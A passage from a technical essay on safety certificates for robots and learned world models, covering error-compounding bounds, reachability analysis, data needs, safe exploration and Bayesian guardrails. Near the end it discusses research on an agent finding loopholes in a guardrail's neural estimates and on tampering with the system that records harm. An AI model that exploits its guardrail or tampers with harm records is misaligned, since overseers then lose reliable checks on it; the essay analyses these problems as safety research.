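Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this reasoning overcounts, because it adds $r$ at every step even when the two predictions have little left in common. They track the overlap instead, which is the probability that the two predictions share. At least a fraction $1 - r/2$ of it survives each step, so the probabilities of harm differ by at most

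$$1 - (1 - r/2)^H.$$

This has the same form as the bound in the footnote, with $r/2$ in place of $e$. The multiplication needs no extra assumption about dependence, because $r$ limits the error in every state, however the robot got there. The improved bound never reaches 1, but at $r = 0.14$ it is 64% after 14 steps and 97% after 50, which is too high to be useful when the limit is 1 in 10,000.

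No tighter bound than this formula is possible using $r$ alone. Lobel and Parr's proof uses a world with two states. In one model, the robot stays in the good state forever. In the other, it falls into the bad state with probability $r/2$ at each step and never gets out. The two models differ by exactly the amount the formula allows.

The lemma's better-known form concerns the expected total of discounted rewards. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both models, so that the total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $G$ be the largest error in the value of any state. At one step, the wrong transition probabilities can move at most $r/2$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, which costs at most $r/(2(1-\gamma))$. The values of the next states may themselves be wrong by up to $G$. Both effects lie one step ahead, so the discount applies to both:

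$$G \le \frac{\gamma r}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma G, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G \le \frac{\gamma r}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon, and the error bound grows with its square. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r = 0.14$, the bound is 693, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's version lowers the bound to 87.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that further improvement has to come from how a model learns, not from a sharper analysis of the gap. That is right if the verifier has only $r$, but an engineer often has more. For example, the 1,000 clean passes gave a separate limit of 0.3% on the collision rate, which limits the risk over 100 passes to 26%. That is still far too high, but it isn't vacuous. The engineer may also know what happens to an error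 after it arises. The two-state world is the worst case because nothing there brings the robot back, whereas a robot that has drifted slightly left can usually steer right.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

The $L_1$ distance is a poor measure of error in predicted positions. If a model predicts an exact position for the robot and is wrong by a millimetre, the prediction and the truth have no outcome in common. Their $L_1$ distance is then 2, the largest possible, and the simulation lemma is vacuous after a single step. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Under this measure, the same error gives a distance of one millimetre.

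Let $d$ be the largest error that the model makes in one step. The Lipschitz constant $L$ now describes the dynamics: two states that are 1 centimetre apart are at most $L$ centimetres apart one step later. At each step, the dynamics stretch the existing error by at most $L$, and the model adds a new error of at most $d$. The error $E_t$ after $t$ steps therefore satisfies

$$E_t \le L\,E_{t-1} + d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_t \le d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}) = d\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1}.$$

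The last expression holds for any $L$ other than 1. If $L = 1$, the errors simply add up to $td$. Suppose the model is wrong by at most a centimetre per step, so $d = 0.01$ metres:

| $L$ | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | never above 0.1 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m | no limit |

The same one-centimetre error can grow to the width of a hand or the length of a bus, depending on the dynamics. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound holds with the Lipschitz constant of the model or of the world, whichever is smaller, and that it is tight for linear deterministic dynamics.

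In other cases it can be very pessimistic, because $L$ is a worst case over all states. One of their examples is a grid with obstacles, where $L$ is 2 because two robots in neighbouring cells can end up two cells apart if both try to move up and an obstacle blocks one of them. Most pairs of robots stay the same distance apart, but the formula still doubles the error at every step.

The theorem also assumes that the robot follows a fixed sequence of actions without adjusting them to measurements. Feedback can change $L$. Suppose each step multiplies the robot's distance from the centre line of an aisle by 1.1. If the robot measures this distance and steers back by 0.2 times as much, the factor becomes 0.9. With the same floor and model, the error now stays below 10 centimetres instead of reaching 11.6 metres. If the measurement can be off by a centimetre, steering adds up to 0.2 centimetres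 to each step's error, and the limit rises to 12 centimetres.

Too much correction is harmful. A robot that steers back by 2.3 times its distance from the line ends up on the other side, 1.2 times as far away, which is worse than not steering at all. The relevant constant therefore describes the policy and the dynamics together. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such a combined constant to bound the error in a policy's value, and a smaller constant gives a smaller bound.

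This gives developers of GS AI a reason to certify policies that respond to what they observe, rather than fixed plans. However, steering can correct the robot's position but can't undo a collision, and the chance that a worker steps out at a blind junction accumulates over the day however well the robot follows its path. Some systems also can't be corrected quickly enough. Early in an epidemic, for example, each case leads to more than one new case, so an error in the estimated number of cases grows with the epidemic.

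### What learned world models do over many steps

Errors measured in learned world models both grow and decay. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected data. Each model received ten true states and then predicted the next 90, using its own predictions as input. The physics tasks were deterministic and the models received the full state, so neither chance nor missing information could explain the errors.

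MoSim, a model that learns how a state changes rather than the state itself, was very accurate on some tasks. Its mean squared error in predicting a rotating body was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.001 for a diffusion model, which builds its predictions by removing noise. But when Li and colleagues varied the horizon on three representative tasks, MoSim's errors grew exponentially, while those of the other models changed less. They point out that MoSim computes each state only from the one before, so it has little chance to correct earlier errors. The other models' predictions may gradually lose the details of the particular trajectory and come to reflect the general dynamics instead. If so, a flat error curve isn't necessarily a good sign, because those details may already be gone.

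On a task with a spinning object, the errors shrank over time, as they do when the dynamics have $L$ below 1. Li and colleagues think they shrank because the object eventually comes to rest, which makes it easy to predict.

*SkyJEPA* (2026) measures the effect more directly, for models of quadrotor drones. Its "compounding ratio" divides a model's error when it builds on its own predictions by its error when it receives the true state at every step. The further the ratio is above 1, the more accuracy the model loses without that feedback. A model that predicts in a compressed internal representation had a lower ratio over long horizons than the baseline and added less new error at each step, so it seems to have improved both $L$ and $d$ in the formula.

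A model's architecture can also rule out exponential growth. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) rescales the signals inside its world models to limit how far the predicted state can move in one step. The prediction's distance from the starting point therefore grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This prevents absurd predictions but doesn't guarantee correct ones, since a model in which nothing ever moves would also satisfy the bound. The paper also uses 100 models instead of the more usual five, because compounding errors make disagreement within a small group a poor guide to uncertainty.

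Long predictions can be useful for training even when their errors compound. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned world model, and longer imagined runs produced better policies over the range tested. The paper suggests that this is because longer runs reach success more often, which gives the policy more to learn from. But a certificate can't benefit from a somewhat wrong simulator the way a policy can. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding errors and finds that they reduce the problem without eliminating it. It argues that researchers should aim for errors that stay bounded and calibrated over the horizon a planner needs, rather than for lower error on a single step.

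None of these measurements provides the $d$ that a certificate requires, because they are averages over test runs and the bound needs a limit that holds in every state the robot might reach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a main corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. The model's average error could still be tiny, because nearly all the data come from the corridor.

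Delgrange proposes that agents estimate the error locally, update the estimate as they collect data, and use it to decide how far ahead to plan. Under the $Hr/2$ bound, for example, an error budget of 1% would allow 200 steps where $r$ is 0.0001 but only two steps where $r$ is 0.01. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test this idea. It describes existing estimates of the error as conservative and often static, since they assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored everything. A verifier that certifies only a few steps at a time also needs a backup controller for when it can't certify the next few.

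### Boxes around moving sets

Bounds can widen even when the model of the dynamics is exact. *Reachability analysis* computes the set of all states a system could be in after each step and checks that the set contains no forbidden states. These sets soon become complicated, so verifiers often enclose each one in a simpler shape, such as a box, and start the next step from there. The box includes some states the system can't reach, and the next box must also cover everything those states could lead to, so the error can grow with each step, which is called the *wrapping effect*.

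The classic example, which *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) revisits, is a square of width 0.1 that rotates around a point without changing size. A weight on a frictionless spring moves this way when its position is plotted against its velocity in suitable units. After the square has turned by an angle $\theta$, the smallest upright box around it is wider by a factor of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is about 1.41 at 45 degrees. Eight such turns return the square to its starting position, but a verifier that draws a new box after every turn and then rotates that box ends up with a width of 1.6, sixteen times too large. Smaller steps make the box grow even more. With a new box after every degree, the width grows about 480-fold in one full turn.

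The box loses the link between position and speed, much as the rectangular set for the drone lost the link between the winds on its two legs. This loss can cancel the benefit of stable dynamics. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies systems whose true states converge to a single point while the computed boxes grow without limit. Suppose the square also shrinks by 20% with every 45-degree turn. After eight turns, the square is about a sixth of its original width, but the box is 2.7 times as wide as at the start. The formula for $E_t$, with $L = 0.8$, would have kept the error bound from growing without limit.

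Verifiers can avoid much of the wrapping by tracking several steps together. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) suggested this as a remedy for errors that build up over many steps, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies it to controllers that use camera images. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step method "concrete" and contrasts it with a "symbolic" one.

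The drawback is a larger problem to solve. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) deals with controllers that run an optimisation before each action, so the verifier has to track the controller's internal calculations as well as the physical state. The number of quantities grows rapidly with the horizon, and drawing a new enclosure around many of them at once adds a lot of error. The paper's method therefore encloses the physical and digital quantities separately.

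### Depth and horizon

A certifier that draws a box after each layer of a neural network suffers from the same wrapping effect, because the network applies one layer after another, much as a trip consists of one step after another. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, prove this for layers that only rotate or reflect their input. With 100 neurons per layer, each layer widens the box about eightfold. After five layers the box is some 32,000 times as wide as the original, although a box eight times as wide would have held every possible output. On ordinary trained networks, they found that modest changes to the input were enough to widen the interval bounds on a class's probability to the full range from 0 to 1. A method that tracks how the neurons depend on the input gave much tighter bounds.

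Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the exact comparison for networks without ReLUs. If the weight matrices are $W_1$ to $W_k$ and every input can change by up to $\epsilon$, the half-widths of the best possible box and of the layer-by-layer box are

$$|W_k \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_k| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

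where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive, and $\epsilon$ stands for a list with the same number in every place. In the expression for the best box, positive and negative effects can cancel before the bars apply. In the other they can't. At the start of training, the ratio between the two widths falls exponentially with depth. Training on interval bounds brings it close to 1, at the price in accuracy that certified classifiers pay.

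Recurrent networks feed part of their output back in at the next time step, so their depth and horizon are almost the same thing. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes two existing ways to verify them. One unrolls the network into an ordinary network with a copy for each time step, which soon becomes too big. The other uses a smaller approximation, whose accumulated errors may leave the result inconclusive. The paper's own method computes exact reachable sets for ReLU networks without unrolling. A robot with a seven-layer controller poses a similar problem, since 1,000 actions require 7,000 layers of computation, with a step of physics after every seventh layer.

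So composition alone doesn't make actions harder to certify than labels. The more important difference is where the uncertainty enters. For a classifier, it all enters at the input, because the layers are known arithmetic. The error formula applies with $d = 0$, and if the bounds are too wide, a better certifier can narrow them. If every layer has $L = 0.9$, an initial change of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0005 after 50 layers. A world model can be wrong at every step, so with the same $L$ but $d = 0.01$, the error bound settles near 0.1, and even a perfect verifier couldn't lower it.

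The designer also fixes a network's depth before anyone certifies it, whereas the horizon depends on the job. A warehouse robot that works all day can take more than 1,000 steps, and a certificate for 1,000 steps doesn't cover the later ones.

A robot, however, can replace its predicted position with a measured one at every step, whereas a classifier cannot check its fourth layer against the truth to correct the fifth. Where the sensors are good and the controlled dynamics are stable, the robot's position need not be much more uncertain over a long horizon than a short one, and the engineer can concentrate on sudden events such as a worker stepping out. Where errors grow and measurements arrive late, accumulated error makes actions much harder to certify than classifications. If an epidemic grows by 11% a day and the model predicts 10%, then after 50 days there are 57% more cases than predicted,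 even if the verifier's arithmetic is exact.

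## A fixed radius against uncertainty that data can reduce

More data can make a classifier easier to certify. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues showed that, in a simple statistical model, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an ordinary one. A year later Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data and raised robust accuracy by more than five points. But extra images change only the network, not the ball around the panda photograph. Its radius is still 8/255, and a certifier still has to cover every image inside it.

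Records from the warehouse change the uncertainty set. The verifier could not certify the full-speed route through the blind junction because workers might step out on up to 0.4% of trips and the robot might then fail to stop in up to 5% of cases. If further records lower those limits to 0.3% and 3%, the worst-case risk falls from 2 to 0.9 in 10,000, and the same verifier can certify the same route for the same robot.

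### How many observations a certificate needs

The radius from Weissman's inequality falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many records. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, and the engineer wants errors in the world model to add at most 1% to the probability of harm. The $Hr/2$ bound then requires an $L_1$ radius of $r = 0.0002$. With the same ten outcomes and 95% confidence, the logarithm in Weissman's formula is again 9.93, so the number of observations for each state-action pair is

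$$n = \frac{2 \times 9.93}{0.0002^2} \approx 500 \text{ million}.$$

At 1,000 passes a day, that would take nearly 1,400 years.

Now suppose the only harm that matters is a collision, which the robot records when it happens. A collision rate of at most 0.0001 per step also keeps the risk over 100 steps to 1%. If the true rate were 0.0001, the chance of $n$ trials without a collision would be $(1-0.0001)^n$, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. That many trials without a collision rule out any higher rate at 95% confidence, and the robot can complete them in a month. If one collision occurs, the engineer needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

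| What the engineer bounds | Observations per pair | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ distance over all ten outcomes, to 0.0002 | 500 million | about 1,400 years |
| One outcome's probability, to within 0.0001, whatever its size | 150 million | about 400 years |
| Collision rate of at most 0.0001, with no collisions seen | 30,000 | 30 days |

The middle row uses Hoeffding's inequality for a single outcome. Considering one outcome instead of ten saves only a factor of about three. The remaining factor of 5,000 comes from the event being rare. After 30,000 trials, the typical sampling error is 0.3 percentage points for an outcome with a true probability of 50%, and 0.006 points for one with a true probability of 0.01%. Weissman's inequality must allow for the larger error because some of the ten outcomes may be common.

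Most of that precision is wasted on harmless distinctions. If the model slightly confuses "robot stops in time" with "robot passes, nobody near", nobody gets hurt, but the $Hr/2$ bound counts any misplaced probability as potentially harmful. The number of observations needed for the $L_1$ set also grows faster than the number of clean trials as the limit gets stricter. To keep the risk of a 100-step trip to the warehouse's limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need 3 million clean trials per pair, compared with 5 trillion observations for the $L_1$ set.

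The bound that needs less data also covers less. If the robot cracks a shelf support and the shelf falls the next day, a log of collisions doesn't include the fall. Testing whole trips takes even less data, since 300 clean trips bound the risk of one trip at 1%, but that bound covers only the route and policy that the engineer tested. A world model that is accurate for every outcome lets a planner evaluate routes that nobody has tried. The engineer can reduce the data needed by modelling in detail only the outcomes that can lead to harm.

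### What more data cannot remove

Missing knowledge is only one source of risk. Suppose the true rates at the junction are 0.3% and 4%, which makes the risk 1.2 in 10,000. Knowing both rates exactly would only confirm that the robot should not cross at full speed. The remaining risk is due to chance, and the engineer can reduce it only by changing the junction or the robot.

Records also predict an opponent's behavior poorly. A thief who learns that the robot stops whenever a box falls in front of it may drop one every night, even if no box fell the year before. The engineer then has to decide what the thief can do and certify against all of it, as a robustness researcher does with a norm ball.

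The world may also keep changing, and *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) shows how much this matters with an urn of five black or white balls. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball. All the player knows about the other four is that they include at least one of each colour. Before any draw, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 20% to 80%. If the player draws repeatedly from the same urn, putting the ball back each time, the share of black draws will eventually reveal the urn's contents.

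In another version, the coin ball keeps its colour, but before every draw a new administrator replaces the other four balls without knowing what came before. A player can learn at most the colour of the coin ball. If it is black, the chance of black on the next draw could still be anywhere between 40% and 80%, even after a million draws. Epstein and Schneider model this with a set of beliefs that shrinks as the player learns about the fixed part, but the set need not shrink to a single distribution and can grow again after a surprise.

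The robot's brakes resemble the fixed urn, at least until they wear, while the workers resemble the changing one if an agency sends a different crew each day. If any crew might step out on 0.1% to 0.4% of trips, the verifier has to keep the upper limit at 0.4% for tomorrow's crew, however long the records are.

Some causes can't be told apart because they always occur together in the records. For example, if the robot has crossed the junction only at night, when the aisles are dark and empty, the records can't show whether it could cross safely in the dark with people about. More data from such nights won't help. An experiment might, but it could put people in front of a robot that might not stop.

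In other cases, making the missing observations would be harmful. Robust MDPs assume approximately known transition probabilities everywhere. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that learning those probabilities from experience requires exploration, including visits to the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### Collecting data inside the certified region

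A verifier blocks an action when there is too little data about it, which prevents the robot from collecting more. The half-speed trips that the verifier allows provide data on how often workers step out, but little on how well the brakes work at full speed.

The engineer can sometimes avoid this circular problem by testing the dangerous part separately. In a closed aisle, the robot can drive at full speed towards a dummy 3,000 times. If it fails to stop in 60 of those tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 2.5%. Even if workers step out on 0.4% of trips, the worst-case risk is 1 in 10,000, which meets the limit. The tests endanger nobody, but the calculation assumes that the robot detects a person as reliably as a dummy.

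Where no such test is possible, the robot can extend the certified region a little at a time. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. It looks for the decision $x$ with the highest value of an unknown function $f$, and every decision it tries along the way must have a value of at least $h$. It starts from a "seed" set of decisions that somebody already knows to be safe. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant $L$, which here limits how fast $f$ can change between similar decisions. If $\ell(x)$ is the current lower confidence bound on $f(x)$, SafeOpt certifies another decision $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$ when

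$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

In an invented example, $x$ is the robot's speed and $f$ is the gap in metres between the robot and the dummy after it stops. The gap must be at least 0.2 metres, and the engineer knows that it shrinks by at most 4 metres for each extra metre per second. Ignoring measurement noise, the search could proceed as follows:

1. At 0.5 metres per second, the gap is 1 metre. It can shrink by 0.8 metres before reaching the limit, so speeds up to 0.7 are safe.
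2. At 0.7, the measured gap is 0.6 metres, which makes speeds up to 0.8 safe.
3. At 0.8, the gap is 0.4 metres, which makes speeds up to 0.85 safe.

If the true gap shrinks by 2 metres for each extra metre per second, the tests approach the true limit of 0.9 without passing it, though with noisy measurements they stop a little short. But if the engineer had wrongly set $L$ to 1, the measurement at 0.5 would have certified a speed of 1.3, at which the robot hits the dummy.

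SafeOpt predicts $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives a confidence interval at every $x$. In each round, it tries the decision with the widest confidence interval among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every decision it tries is safe, and that after a finite number of rounds it finds a decision nearly as good as the best one it can safely reach. The proof also requires bounds on the noise and on the complexity of $f$. The decision SafeOpt finds may not be the best overall. If the robot's load topples at speeds between 0.9 and 1.1 but is stable above that, SafeOpt will never reach the faster speeds.

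SafeOpt was tested on recorded data, so its mistakes could not harm anyone. In one test, the algorithm had to recommend films without choosing any that the user had rated below average. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, an ordinary search algorithm broke this rule on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, while SafeOpt's first four were all acceptable. Another test used measurements of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries. In both tests, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and made few unsafe choices.

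*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller. Each trial is a separate decision, but a robot that learns while it works must also be able to get back from wherever an experiment takes it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to this case. It uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like a height in a bowl. If every state below a certain height leads to a lower one, a system that starts below that height stays below it.

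Their algorithm checks this condition against the worst case in the model's confidence interval. Suppose height is the robot's distance from the centre line of an aisle. At 50 centimetres, the model predicts 45 for the next step, give or take 2, so the robot certainly moves inwards. At 100 centimetres, where it has never been, the model predicts 90, give or take 15, so it might move outwards. Data collected nearer the line may narrow the second interval to 90, give or take 6. If the condition also holds at every distance between 50 and 100 centimetres, the certified region extends to 100 centimetres.

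Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one, no experiment takes the system out of it, and exploration eventually certifies as much as could an ideal learner with nearly exact knowledge. They assume dynamics without randomness, a known limit on how fast the dynamics change, a model with reliable confidence intervals, a Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that is safe near the target. In a simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum without dropping it, and the certified region had grown considerably after 50 data points.

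The practical algorithm in that simulation had weaker guarantees. The theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower ones that hold with high probability at each state, but not at all states at once. They also checked the condition on a grid, which is feasible for a pendulum with two state variables but not for a system with many.

Later methods address some of these problems. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) plan several steps ahead and require every plan to end where a safe action is still available. They tested this on simple pendulum and cart systems. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* chooses experiments directly from the Gaussian process, without the grid or an additional setting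 for smoothness. It still relies on the Gaussian process to describe the unknown function correctly.

In his 2026 research agenda, Delgrange suggests extending *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under every plausible world model. When the safety margin shrinks, the verifier would reject risky updates and direct the agent to collect data where the model is weakest. He notes that existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces, and that recent versions for deep networks offer no practical algorithm that uses the world model to act. The guarantee also only compares the new policy with the old one, so a small improvement on a dangerous policy may still be dangerous.

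These methods suit quantities such as speed and braking distance, where similar actions have similar effects. They offer little help with the test for dangerous DNA, because changing a few letters of a sequence can turn a harmless protein into a toxin.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter design an idealised agent that handles unfamiliar actions without a Lipschitz constant. The agent starts with a countable list of world models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, and plans for the worst model among them. It can also ask a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose the next action.

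The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, for example the robot entering the battery room. Let $\mu$ be the true world model and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. The list also contains a "doomsday" version of $\mu$, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Write $c_E$ for the prior probability of this version divided by $w(\mu)$. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

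$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so more data does not change their relative probability. The true model probably keeps a reasonable share of the agent's belief, and if it does, so does the doomsday version. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent includes the doomsday version in its worst case and assigns a value of zero to any plan that causes $E$. It then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The agent therefore stays safe because of uncertainty that it cannot reduce alone. If the mentor enters the battery room and the reward stays positive, that observation refutes the doomsday version.

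The theorem requires that the true model be on the list and that a program can recognise $E$ within set limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe $E$ themselves, which is useful when they can't foresee how the agent might fail. But $\beta$ can need to be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, keeping the chance of failure to 1% takes $\beta = 0.9999999$. An agent this cautious would also avoid many useful new things until the mentor had tried them.

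Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they don't say how long this takes. They point out that no general bound on lost reward is possible, because an environment may contain traps from which the agent can't recover. The agent also requires too much computation to run unless its list of models is very simple.

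### Bounding harm under an unknown theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar mathematics to a guardrail that checks proposed actions one at a time. They call each candidate world model a theory. The guardrail has to limit the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

The first result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. If the prior gives the true theory a positive probability and no two theories make identical predictions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true one. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, this theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true probability. The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so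 an engineer can't tell when the guarantee begins to hold.

Their other main bound doesn't need independent observations, and it holds at every time at once. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, which adds up the probabilities of that theory and all those above it. Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

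$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{kept theories}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}).$$

The proof relies on the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P^*$. In that case, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the running total is at most 1.

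Suppose four theories of the full-speed route had equal priors, and the records so far have produced these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Collisions per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 2 |
| D | 2% | 2% | 10 |

With $\alpha = 10\%$, the guardrail keeps A and B, and their worst case of 0.8 is within the limit of 1. But each theory had a prior of 25%, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 1.25%. With $\alpha$ that low, the guardrail keeps all four theories and blocks the trip. A little over 13,000 further trips without a collision would eliminate C and D, and the guardrail would then allow the trip. Because it blocks trips until then, the robot would have to make those 13,000 under supervision.

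A richer list of theories means the guarantee needs a smaller $\alpha$. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail will keep very improbable theories that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data there is.

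Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 25 pulls. The arms with the highest rewards therefore tend to be the most dangerous. They compared their guardrails with one that uses the average prediction of all theories and one that knows the true theory, running 10,000 episodes for each setting.

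When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. Each theory starts with a prior of 1/1,024, and the theorem gives no information unless $\alpha$ is below that, so the better-performing settings probably had no useful guarantee. Even a guardrail that used the true theory did not reliably prevent explosions when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per pull. If every pull carried exactly that chance, 93% of episodes would end in an explosion.

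This test was favourable because the true theory was on the list and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. For real problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the posterior with neural networks, and they ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the networks' estimates. If the agent can find them, the guardrail is vulnerable to adversarial examples, the problem that robustness certificates address.

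Their framework also includes a case that data cannot settle. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recorder works, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. If somebody tampers with the recorder, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. For a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the first act of tampering. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse that act. As with the battery room, safety depends on keeping a possibility that the data can't exclude.

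### An adversary that ignores what the robot has learned

The verifier may be unable to use what a robot has learned. Suppose the drone on the two-leg route measures the wind on the first leg and finds $x = 0.9$. If the wind is constant, the risk on the second leg, $0.1(1-x)$, is 1%. But if the model's state contains only the drone's position, a rectangular set lets the adversary choose $x = 0$ for the second leg, and the verifier still reports 10%.

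A planner that minimises this worst case has no reason to measure the wind, because the measurement can't change the worst case. The same problem affects slower learning. After 1,000 clean passes, the upper limit on the collision rate at the junction was 0.3%. If the robot then makes 29,000 more clean passes but the verifier keeps the old set, the adversary may still choose 0.3% for the next pass, although the records now support a limit of 0.01%.

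The engineer can recover most of this information by recomputing the set every night. Taking account of learning within a plan requires a set that depends on what the robot has observed so far. Epstein and Schneider (2003) developed a theory of choice that permits this, in which rectangularity applies to histories of observations. Their 2007 model of learning builds on it. With $s^t$ for the history up to time $t$ and $\mathcal{P}_t(s^t)$ for the distributions that remain plausible after it, the value of a plan is

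$$U_t(s^t) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t(s^t)} \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u_t + \beta\, U_{t+1}(s^{t+1})\bigr],$$

where $u_t$ is the immediate benefit and $\beta$ now discounts the future. The adversary still chooses at each step, but only from distributions that fit the history. This also keeps plans consistent, so a plan that is best at the start remains best as observations arrive. Without that property, a verifier may reject the rest of a plan that it certified earlier, as happened with the robot that chose its aisle by tossing a coin.

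The disadvantage is the number of histories, which reaches ten billion after ten steps with ten possible outcomes each. If the order of events doesn't matter, the verifier needs to track only the numbers of passes and failures. That shortcut works for brakes that stay the same all day, but not for crews whose habits change.

Where the dynamics are stable and the robot can test them safely, reducible uncertainty makes certified action easier than certified classification over a fixed ball. A refusal there can be temporary, because more data may justify the same action later. This advantage is much smaller in an economy or an epidemic, where behaviour changes while people collect the data and nobody can repeat the dangerous cases 30,000 times.

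## Declining to classify against declining to act

When a classifier declines to label the panda photograph, someone can review the photograph later, and it won't have changed. But a robot that stands still in an aisle because the verifier rejected its route is in the way of anyone coming round the corner.

### When a classifier should abstain

Research on abstention goes back to 1970, when Chow published a rule for it. Count the cost of a wrong label as 1 and of a right one as 0, and let $d$ now stand for the cost of abstaining. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

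$$p < 1 - d.$$

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining, which leaves a person to check the photograph, has a loss of $d = 0.2$. The classifier should then abstain if the top class has a probability below 80%. If a photograph is 70% likely to show a panda, the expected loss is 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining. With only two classes, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the classifier should never abstain if $d$ is above 0.5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which $d$ can vary with the input, so abstaining on a road sign can have a larger loss than abstaining on a holiday photograph.

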